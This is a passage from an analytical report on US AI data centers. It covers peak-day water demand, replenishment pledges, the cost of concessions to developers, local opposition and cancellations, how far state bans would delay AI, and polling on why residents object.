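Dry cooling reduces total water use on either grid. But if the site already used water only on hot days, at Microsoft's average rate, dry cooling would save just 33 million gallons on site. If electricity use rose by 8 percent (it would probably rise less), power plants would evaporate another 8 million gallons on the gas grid, or 46 million at the national average. At the national average, total water use would therefore increase by 13 million gallons.

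Dry cooling might still leave the town better off, because power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink, while municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water. A town whose treatment plant is running at its limit gains from it even if a power plant a hundred miles away draws more water from a river.

Dry cooling also needs a lot of fans. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports 172 at Mount Pleasant, each 20 feet across. Neighbors sued Microsoft in July 2026 over noise, light and dust at the site (Cawley, *The 'world's most powerful AI data center' hit with massive class-action lawsuit*, 2026). Crews are still building a second data center next door, so the fans may not be the main source of the noise.

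### Small nationally, large on a hot day

Data centers use very little of the country's water. If their water efficiency does not improve, Han and colleagues expect them to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year by 2030, or 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what public water systems supply. Crop irrigation accounts for 43 percent of water withdrawals in the contiguous United States, at least 260 times as much as data centers would withdraw in 2030.

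Han and colleagues object to the popular comparison of data centers with golf courses, which use about 1.5 billion gallons of water a day, around 20 times what data centers withdrew in 2024. They point out that drinking water makes up about 10 percent or less of what golf courses use. If golf courses use 150 million gallons of drinking water a day, data centers would withdraw more than that by 2030 in eight of the nine scenarios the researchers modeled. Data centers also evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw, while other customers of public systems return most of theirs through the sewers. Data centers' share of the water that public systems permanently lose could therefore reach 4 to 7 percent by 2030.

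These shares are still modest, and the realistic risk is a local water shortage rather than a national one. Towns can't easily pipe in water from other regions, and a water system has to meet demand on the busiest day of the year. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress.

A data center's water use on a peak day can be far higher than its yearly average. Microsoft compares water use at its Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, site to a restaurant's, and the City of Janesville, also in Wisconsin, tells its residents that the site uses about 8,000 gallons a day. That is a fair average for the first phase. But the first phase could draw 234,000 gallons on a peak day, according to records released by the city of Racine, which supplies the water, after an environmental group sued. Wisconsin Public Radio reports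 that later phases would raise the peak to 702,000 gallons a day and the yearly total to 8.4 million gallons.

The campus would use 8.4 million gallons of water a year, which averages about 23,000 gallons a day, or about what 70 homes use. On the hottest day, it would need as much water as 2,100 homes. Racine's pumps, pipes and treatment plant have to be big enough for that peak, even though the campus would use its yearly total in 12 days at that rate.

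The peaking factor is the ratio of water use on the busiest day to water use on the average day. It is about 30 at Mount Pleasant, 3 to 10 at most data centers that use evaporative cooling, and 1.5 to 2.5 for typical water-system customers. A developer that switches from year-round cooling towers to evaporative cooling only on hot days can cut its yearly water use sharply while its peak daily use hardly changes. Storage tanks can cover a few hours of peak demand but not a month-long heat wave.

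Many water utilities have little spare capacity. A 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on a peak day. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare at their own peak. Han and colleagues argue that conditions are probably similar or worse now, because the cost of overdue repairs has grown.

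In Newton County, Georgia, a company proposing a data center asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day, and a representative of the water authority replied, "we just don't have the water". The upgrades needed for new industrial customers and other growth could raise local water rates by 33 percent over two years unless the county finds outside funding. In Iowa, West Des Moines Water Works announced in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use, a condition that a yearly target would not have met.

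Outsiders often can't find out a data center's peak daily water use. Trygve M. (2026), in *Analyst Notes*, writes that there is little public data on data centers' water use and that nobody has collected it in one place. Microsoft has promised to publish its water use for each US region where it has data centers. This will help, but residents also need the highest daily figure for each site.

### Replenishing water somewhere else

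Several technology companies have promised to become "water positive", meaning they will replenish more water than they use. They pay for projects such as leak repairs and wetland restoration, then count the estimated volume replenished against their own use. Microsoft replenished about 14.3 million cubic meters in the year to June 2025 and withdrew 13.3 million, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). It was the first year the company replenished more than it withdrew, even though its withdrawals rose 14 percent.

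Replenishment has the same weaknesses as annual matching of clean power, starting with location. Microsoft's total covers the whole world, so a restored wetland in one country can offset a data center's water use in another. The company's January 2026 pledge is stricter because it promises to restore water in the same districts where its data centers use it. But Microsoft says it is still working toward its goal of replenishing more than it withdraws in every priority region.

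Timing is harder to fix. Microsoft compares leak repairs, which make water available to customers at once, to a deposit in a checking account, and wetlands to a savings account. Wetlands can recharge groundwater and reduce floods, but water that seeps into an aquifer over several years doesn't help a treatment plant that is at its limit this July.

Even leak repairs, which save water every day, may not cover the peak. If Microsoft repaired leaks that were losing 23,000 gallons a day from Racine's pipes, the savings over a year would offset all the water the finished Mount Pleasant campus uses. But on the hottest day the campus would draw 702,000 gallons, and the utility would still have to supply the other 679,000.

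Han and colleagues propose a different standard, "Pipe Neutral", under which a developer would leave the host community with as much spare water capacity as it had before. Some of Microsoft's projects come close. The company helped pay for a water tower and an underground storage well in West Des Moines, and in Mecklenburg County, Virginia, it paid to double the capacity of two water treatment plants, according to Microsoft's *Building Community-First Infrastructure*. In Quincy, Washington, it worked with the city to build a plant that treats and reuses the company's cooling water, which cut its use of drinking water there by 97 percent.

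The researchers also suggest that water and power utilities plan together, so that a data center with both kinds of cooling can evaporate water when the grid is short of power and run its compressors when the town is short of water. On the worst days of a heat wave, though, power and water may both be short, and the data center would have to cut back its computing.

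## What the concessions cost and whether they slow AI

Concessions can raise a developer's expenses, delay its project or both, and delay usually costs more. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt US data center for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In their model, opening a year late reduces the site's value over its 12-year life by about $550 million, while paying double for electricity throughout reduces it by $441 million.

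Even a long delay at one site may not slow AI, because the company might install the same chips somewhere else. The delay slows AI only if suitable buildings and power are scarcer than chips.

### The cost in money

Suppose a one-gigawatt data center runs at 80 percent of capacity, so it uses about 7,000 gigawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs $490 million a year. The owner agrees to buy new clean power at a 50 percent premium, cool the site without water and pay for $2 billion of grid upgrades.

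| Concession | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| New clean power | 50% premium | $245 million |
| Dry cooling, extra electricity | 8% more, at the higher price | $59 million |
| Dry cooling, extra capacity for hot days | 330 megawatts at PJM's latest price | $40 million |
| Grid upgrades | $200 million a year, as in the earlier tariff example | $200 million |
| Total | | $544 million |

Chips cost far more than the concessions. Bank of America research, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, puts computing equipment at about 80 percent of capital spending, which would be $32 billion for a $40 billion site. If the owner writes that off over five years and everything else over 20, the site would cost $6.8 billion a year before electricity. The clean-power premium would add less than 4 percent to that, and the whole package of concessions would add 8 percent.

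The concessions would also take only 2 to 5 percent of revenue, depending on which revenue estimate is right. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. That is roughly twice Cleanview's estimate.

Compensating other customers for higher prices could cost more than all the other promises together. In the earlier capacity auction example, a one-gigawatt data center that did this owed $730 million a year. Adding that would bring the total to about $1.3 billion, or 5 to 13 percent of revenue.

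These percentages will look worse if AI earns less than investors hope. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue (MacCarthy and Klaus 2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*). Technology stocks lost about $3 trillion in value the next month. Microsoft could still afford the package in a downturn, but a smaller company that borrows heavily to rent out computing capacity might not.

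### The cost in time

The whole package costs $544 million a year for 12 years, which is worth about $3.7 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. A one-year delay costs $5.5 billion if the Carnegie figure scales up to a gigawatt, so the package costs about as much as an eight-month delay. A developer gains by accepting it if that opens the site a year sooner, but not if it saves only six months. The comparison is rough because much of the industry's financial data is private and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

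Flexible connections are the easiest concession to justify. At the lowest curtailment level in the Duke study, a data center gives up 0.25 percent of its energy. That would cost a one-gigawatt site at most about $60 million a year in revenue, far less than opening a year earlier would be worth.

On-site gas can also save a year or more, even with the wait for equipment. Doubling the price of the turbines costs a 100-megawatt site $168 million over its life, slightly less than a three-month delay would cost. A long wait for an air permit would therefore hurt developers much more than paying for catalysts and cleaner machines. A regulator who wants catalysts could offer a quick permit to anyone who installs them.

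Clean power causes the most serious conflict. A large US data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. In 2024, new power plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then took another 35 months to start operating. A rule that new clean supply must be running before a data center opens could therefore delay the opening by nearly three and a half years.

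Developers canceled 86 gigawatts of planned solar farms, nearly 80 of batteries and 54 of wind farms in 2025, according to Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025). Local opposition blocked power projects at a particularly high rate where data centers were adding demand fastest.

A developer can avoid the delay by signing contracts for additional clean plants before the data center opens, even if the plants start running later. But if efficient gas plants powered the one-gigawatt site until then, they would emit about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A climate group that opposes any new gas would have to accept either those emissions or a later opening.

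Dry cooling needn't delay construction, and it may spare the developer a dispute over water. Any slowdown comes from the extra power it needs. Where the grid connection is the limit, a site that uses more of its power for compressors can run fewer chips on hot afternoons.

Reviews and pauses can cost more than the improvements they lead to. Brookings reports that New York has paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend offering faster reviews to projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid. This offer works only if the government can shorten the wait, but a government that can do so has a lot of bargaining power.

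Most demands have a version that fast growth can accommodate:

| Demand | Compatible with fast growth | Likely to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect household bills | Payment in advance for upgrades, and faster connection for flexible sites | No new connections until regulators agree on rates |
| Cut emissions | Contracts for additional clean plants before opening | Clean plants running before opening |
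| Protect air quality | Strict pollution limits with a quick permit | A separate negotiation over each site |
| Save water | A limit on use on the hottest day | A ban on evaporation where power is short |
| Protect neighbors | Noise limits and setbacks that developers know in advance | A pause with no end date |

### What opposition has cost so far

Opposition causes delays too. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. The same group counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

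Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the energy news outlet Heatmap, counts only canceled projects. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that it found 25 in 2025, and Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports at least 20 more in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) give later counts. McLaren's figures come from Relae, another group that tracks these disputes.

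| Count | Period | Projects | Value | Power demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | not given |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | not given |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | not given |
| Heatmap Pro, canceled | 2025 | 25 | over $50 billion | 4.7 gigawatts |
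| Heatmap Pro, canceled | January–March 2026 | 20 | $41.7 billion | 3.5 gigawatts |
| Relae, stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | not given |

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, formally denying seven and blocking four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025.

The United States had nearly 54 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, according to Data & Society (2026), a research institute. Gizmodo cites a BloombergNEF forecast that demand will reach 106 gigawatts by 2035, which implies growth of about 5 gigawatts a year. If all the projects canceled in 2025 had been real and nobody had replaced them, opposition would have eliminated almost a year of growth.

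Data center construction has reached a record. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 and that only 1.4 percent of it was vacant. Companies therefore have little spare space to use when a project is delayed.

The dollar totals for canceled projects probably leave out most of the computing equipment, which a company can install elsewhere. Heatmap Pro's canceled projects from early 2026 average about $12 billion per gigawatt, far below the $40 billion assumed above for a site with its chips. Fortune puts blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest companies. Moody's, the credit rating agency, considered the semiconductor shortage a more acute limit than local opposition.

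Opposition is also rarely the only cause of a delay. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Data center hate is snowballing* that projects also wait for regulators, utilities and an aging grid. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity that developers worldwide had promised for 2026 showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Since building typically takes 12 to 18 months, much of that capacity was going to be late regardless of local opposition.

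But the counts leave out projects that nobody proposed because a restriction was already in place. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer has filed a plan.

### Duplicates, relocations and a reversed refusal

Some canceled projects were duplicate proposals for the same data center. PJM's public advocate has said that a company may seek permits for one data center in four or five places, according to Common Dreams. A count of cancellations could therefore include several for a data center that still opens on schedule somewhere else.

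Other projects move to a new site. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one about 100 miles away in Stokes County. A reader commenting on the article disputes that this was the same project, because the Matthews site covered 120 acres and the Stokes County site covers 1,800, next to a coal plant. If the reader's figures are right, opposition in Matthews didn't reduce construction in the state. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites another project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line.

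Saline Township, Michigan, refused a $16 billion data center, but the developer sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead there. Fortune reports that construction began within weeks of the refusal. A rural township has much less money for lawyers than a company that loses billions from a year's delay.

Developers can leave a country too. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a new data center. A one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

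Moving still takes time, which gives developers a reason to make concessions. Understanding AI, citing Heatmap, reports that 40 percent of projects that met local opposition were canceled. If cancellation delayed the owner of the one-gigawatt site by two years, a 40 percent risk would cost about $4.4 billion on average, more than the $3.7 billion package. If the delay were only one year, the average cost would be $2.2 billion, and the developer would do better to offer only part of the package.

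Concessions don't always win approval. The developers of Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt site in Florida, promised to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings back far enough that drivers couldn't see them. They still lost a key vote at the county planning board. Heatmap reports that they withdrew in February 2026 after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI.

Moving projects elsewhere may also be getting harder. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. They cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause.

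### How much a state ban would delay AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but rejects many of the complaints about data centers, reports the estimate. It assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, so relocation would shorten the delay.

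A simple calculation gives a longer delay in construction. If developers spread new capacity evenly over 50 states, a one-year ban in one of them would delay national construction by a fiftieth of a year, or about 175 hours. Narayanan's figure is consistent with this only if 3 to 6 percent of that delay carries over to AI progress. That is plausible for an average state, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the ban and many data centers do work that has little to do with developing new models. According to Asterisk, AI made up about a quarter of all data center workloads in 2025.

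Developers don't spread data centers evenly across states. If a state would have hosted a fifth of the year's new capacity, a one-year ban there would set national construction back by 73 days. If every state that backs a pause imposed one for a year, and those states really do have 41 percent of planned capacity, the setback would be about five months.

Those five months would delay AI progress by only four to nine days at the conversion rate implied by Narayanan's estimate, but by the full five months if progress depended entirely on new computing capacity. The conversion rate therefore affects the delay much more than the number of states does. It depends largely on whether the companies would have used the missing capacity to develop new models.

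### Training sites and serving sites

Data centers can train new models or run existing ones for users. Masley says that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and that, to his knowledge, no local restriction has blocked any of them. Training needs mostly power and empty land, so developers can choose remote places where few people will object. He thinks bans on new data centers mainly make AI slower and more expensive for users, while the most capable models keep improving.

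MacCarthy and Klaus expect the opposite, arguing that scarcer capacity will make training more expensive and that companies will shift computing to serving customers, which earns revenue. They also think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. If rivals face the same shortage, each has less reason to fear falling behind.

Masley is probably right about where the bans fall, but companies can still choose which activity loses computing power, because they can use many of the same chips for training models and serving customers. A company that can't build a new serving site might give customers some of the capacity it had meant for training. A company that believes the best model will win the market would cut back on serving instead, while one whose investors want revenue soon would cut back on training. November's fall in technology stocks makes cuts to training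 more likely than they were a year ago.

Training sites could also become more exposed to delays as they grow. On-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to struggle to supply the largest planned campuses, which will draw several gigawatts. Those campuses will eventually need large grid connections, and neighbors and regulators along the route can delay a new power line even if nobody lives near the data center. Developers could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to a more permissive state.

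Some frontier training already happens near people's homes. If the NAACP wins an order to shut down xAI's turbines, the company might have to interrupt training Grok in Memphis, even though the lawsuit is about air pollution.

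## Whether the offers satisfy the people who object

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of American voters who would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42 to 75 percent. During that period, Microsoft, Anthropic and the companies behind the Ratepayer Protection Pledge promised that data centers would pay their own way. If people object mainly to the costs, those promises should have slowed the rise.

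### A year of pledges and rising opposition

The figures come from four Heatmap Pro polls that asked the same question, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose fastest in the months around the pledge's signing in March, from 51 percent in February 2026 to 70 percent in May. The August poll of 2,045 registered voters had a margin of error of 2.3 points, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

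The promises did not stop opposition from growing, but they may have slowed it. In May only 9 percent of voters knew that technology companies had signed the pledge, according to the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a poll by a right-leaning policy group. Even those voters could not yet have seen lower bills, because capacity prices take years to respond. And Heatmap asked about data centers in general, so someone who would accept a quiet site that paid all its costs could still have said no.

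Electricity bills probably explain part of the rise. In August 2025, 28 percent of voters blamed new data centers "a lot" for higher power prices. By May 2026 more than half did, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. But voters blamed data centers about equally in most parts of the country, even though data centers have clearly raised prices in only a few areas, most notably PJM's. In the West, where wildfire costs have pushed up rates, data centers came within one point of being the most blamed cause. People there seem to be reacting to news about data centers and to bills that rose for other reasons. A tariff that fully shielded them from data center costs would not lower those bills, and they might keep blaming data centers.

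Other pollsters also find opposition rising, but from different starting points. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. The results depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. Gallup (2026) offered only degrees of support and opposition, and found 71 percent opposed in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) offered a neutral answer, which 25 percent chose, and found 61 percent opposed in the summer. The most recent figures are from November. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) cites exit polls from the midterm elections in which about 76 percent were opposed, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57 percent opposed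 later that month.

### Surveys that describe an offer

Third Way, a center-left think tank, asked about data centers that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to ratepayers. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that 43 percent supported building them in their state and 41 percent were opposed. It does not give the sample size.

That is a much better result for developers than most recent polls on ordinary data centers. But 41 percent is a lot of opposition to a project that has dealt with two of the main complaints, and the question was about the whole state. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which 52 percent of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their state and 65 percent in their own town. If the same 13-point gap applied to Third Way's question, a majority would oppose even this model data center in their town. A slight majority of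 the 100 swing voters in Third Way's June 2026 online focus group opposed the idea.

The Rainey Center's results look far better for developers. In May 2026, the center polled 1,010 registered voters online and told them that modern data centers recycle water much like car washes do, and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to 10 years. It then reported a "net shift" of 31 points, the strongest result in three waves of polling.

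After hearing the statement, 37 percent of voters said they had become more supportive and 6 percent said less supportive, and the 31 points are the difference. A firm opponent who became slightly less firm would count among the 37 percent, and the center doesn't report how many opponents became supporters. Masley had cited the figure as evidence that people stop worrying once they learn the facts about water, but he withdrew the point when a reader explained how the center had calculated it.

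Asking people directly whether something influenced them can also exaggerate its effect. According to Lundry, the pollster TrueDot.ai tested this in an October 2026 survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent reported an influence. The Rainey Center did offer "no change in my view" as an answer, but people could still have reported a change to show that they had been listening.

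A more reliable method is to give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) did this with 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. One group also read that seven golf courses use as much water, and another that 100,000 homes use as much electricity. More than 60 percent of voters in each group opposed a local data center.

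This is bad news for an industry that hopes to win people over with comparisons. It is weaker evidence about concessions, because nobody in the experiment heard a promise to use less, and a comparison with 100,000 homes is hardly reassuring. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, later tested local investments. It randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their views before and after. Unlike the Rainey Center's design, this one can show how many opponents an offer converts.

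The Rainey Center also polled voters on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and 56 percent supported it while 14 percent opposed it. The center described the pledge as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, although it is voluntary. When the center told respondents in a later question that nobody could enforce the pledge, only 15 percent thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it law.

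### Clean power and flexible connections

Clean power produced the largest change of opinion in any of these polls. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, commissioned a survey of 1,003 registered voters in April 2026. According to the Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), 35 percent supported a data center in their community and 44 percent were opposed. When the question specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points. The pollster also asked about particular sources of power:

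| Data center in the voter's own community | Support minus opposition |
|---|---|
| No power source mentioned | −9 points |
| New wind and solar instead of fossil fuels | +39 points |
| New diesel or gas generators next to the site | −18 points |
| New coal plants | −21 points |

Voters liked a project less when told it would use on-site gas or diesel than when told nothing about its power source. Wind and solar even eased worries about utility bills. The share of voters who expected a local data center to have a positive effect or no effect on their bills rose from 35 to 53 percent when they were told it would run on clean energy.

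Developers may not get a swing of 40 points or more. The survey question compared clean power with fossil fuels, which encourages people to judge the fuel rather than the data center. It also described a site that runs on wind and solar, which annual matching does not deliver. The survey took place just before Heatmap found opposition at 70 percent. In rural counties that had already fought over a data center, most voters supported a clean-powered one, but by a smaller margin than voters elsewhere.

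In a survey that Jigar Shah describes in *Put Data Centers to Work*, flexible connections raised support for data centers less than an offer to pay for local batteries did. The survey, by the research arm of the British energy company Octopus, the Centre for Net Zero, found that only 22 percent of people supported data centers that connect in the standard way and pass the cost of local grid upgrades on to bills. Support rose to 43 percent if the grid could cut off the data center before any home lost power. A third option, in which developers would pay for batteries in nearby homes and businesses in exchange for a faster connection, won 67 percent support, with 12 percent opposed.

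Shah does not give the sample or the question wording, and Octopus sells home energy equipment, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The ranking is still plausible, because people can see a battery in their garage, while a flexible connection protects them from a blackout they may never have expected. One focus group participant called such equipment "real money, not vague promises".

### The price of consent

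Some developers offer residents cash. In June 2026 the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a data center in their area. It asked those 2,642 how large a one-time tax rebate for every local resident would have to be for them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million. The median rose to $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000.

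Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A developer could afford that for a one-gigawatt site, where a year's delay costs about $5.5 billion. Taken at face value, the survey also suggests that the payment would win majority support. About 17 percent of respondents already supported a local data center, and half of the rest said they would change their minds for $10,000 or less, bringing total support to about 59 percent.

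Heatmap got a much less encouraging answer in October, when it polled 2,500 registered voters. According to *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026), the question offered a one-time cash payment and let people answer that no amount would be enough, which a majority did. Among those who would take the money, the median amount they required was again around $10,000, so a payment of that size would satisfy perhaps a quarter of voters.

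Some people in each survey refused any amount. The wording may explain part of the difference between the results, since a tax rebate negotiated with local government sounds more respectable than cash from a developer. Opposition had also grown since June. Heatmap's wording is closer to what happened in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where the developer NorthPoint offered residents $10,000 each, which they compared to a bribe. President Trump, however, wrote in October that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", and urged developers to pay communities a "dividend".

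### The building or the AI inside it

If people object to AI itself, no improvement to a data center will satisfy them, because even one that used no water and raised nobody's bill would still run AI.

The Annenberg survey is some of the best evidence that the building matters more to opponents than AI itself. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country was statistically unchanged (42 percent, then 39). Heavy users of AI were far less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent compared with 64).

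The reasons opponents give are also mostly about the building rather than AI. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also reports that about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Masley calculates that between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI itself, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlap.

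Masley also doubts that people are using data centers to hit back at the technology industry. Amazon is one of the best-liked institutions in the country, and its warehouses are popular, even though they would be the most obvious target for anyone who wanted to hurt it. He admits that it would suit him if the backlash were about facts, since he has spent a lot of time correcting claims about data centers.

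The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults in August 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that a local data center was the least popular of 10 kinds of development, with 26 percent in favor and 46 percent opposed. Support for building more data centers in America varied widely with their purpose. People favored those for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 18 points, but opposed those for training AI models by 2 points.

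Location mattered about as much as purpose. Net support was 20 points lower for AI data centers than for banking data centers, and it was another 18 points lower for a data center in the respondent's own community than for AI data centers somewhere in America. The comparison is rough because the local question did not mention AI. Still, it suggests that a developer starts with less support for an AI site and also faces the usual local resistance to a large building.

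Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) adds that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They tend to be more pessimistic about other developments too, but the gap between them and other people is much wider for data centers. The National Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but their answers about data centers seemed to reflect their opinion of the AI industry more.

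Both sets of findings can be right. Views of AI help predict who opposes a data center, but the Annenberg figures suggest that a change in those views didn't cause this year's rise in opposition. A steady dislike of AI could still have contributed. Someone who has disliked AI since 2023 may not have thought about data centers until a developer filed plans nearby, and then had little reason to trust the developer.

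A Harvard survey suggests developers may be paying too much attention to electricity bills. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center nearby would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that it was nearly three times as important as anything else the survey measured.

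In that survey, people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The estimated effect fell by about half once the analysis accounted for people's other expectations, including for the quality of life. But "quality of life" is so broad that people's answers about it may partly restate their support or opposition instead of explaining it. Someone who already opposes a data center will naturally say that it would make the area worse. The survey also took place before most of the rise in opposition, when about 40 percent of people supported a local data center and 32 percent opposed one.

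Bills were voters' top worry about data centers in TrueDot's October survey, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each and water at 13 percent. Bill protections, flexible connections and low-water cooling therefore address the main worry of about half of voters, but they leave out many others, including those most worried about harms from AI.

### What the four concessions leave out

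The concessions can make some complaints worse, including those about noise. Sixteen percent of opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned pollution, a category that included noise. Protections for electricity bills don't reduce noise, and on-site turbines and dry-cooling fans can add to it. Developers could help by adding quieter equipment, setbacks and enforceable noise limits to their offers.

Objections about land use are harder to satisfy. In the Rainey Center's poll, 51 percent said data centers use too much land that should go to housing, farming or open space, while only 26 percent called them a legitimate use of it. When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent would leave it empty and 33 percent would build a data center. Developers can choose old industrial sites, but if they build on a farm, using clean power doesn't replace the lost farmland.

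Many residents are angry about tax breaks. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, estimates that tax breaks for data centers cost Georgia $2.5 billion a year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion, according to NationofChange. The Spokesman-Review reports that support in Virginia for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in a later poll. Nearly three-quarters of Oregon voters oppose them, as Dirk VanderHart (2026) reports for Oregon Public Broadcasting.

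Companies' gifts to a community look less generous when compared with the tax exemptions companies receive. Crook County, Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centers, gave up $29 million in property taxes to corporate exemptions in 2024. Meta has donated about $2 million to the county's schools over a decade, according to the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026). A company could answer this complaint by turning down the exemption.

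Secrecy makes it hard for residents to judge any offer. Critics quoted by Common Dreams accuse developers of making local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, and the governor of Illinois has asked legislators to regulate such agreements. The industry has also been secretive about its advertising. A Heatmap reporter traced a series of pro-data-center advertisements, on websites with no contact details, to a nonprofit set up by the Data Center Coalition. The coalition's chief executive, Josh Levi, defended the campaign by arguing that "silence breeds mistrust", but would not say how much it was spending.

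Many people want the right to refuse, whatever the terms. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48 percent said the community should have the main say through a public vote, and 9 percent chose the federal government. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who said the data centers themselves had. Wilmington, Ohio, held a vote on its council's decision to rezone 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. Lundry reports that about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning.

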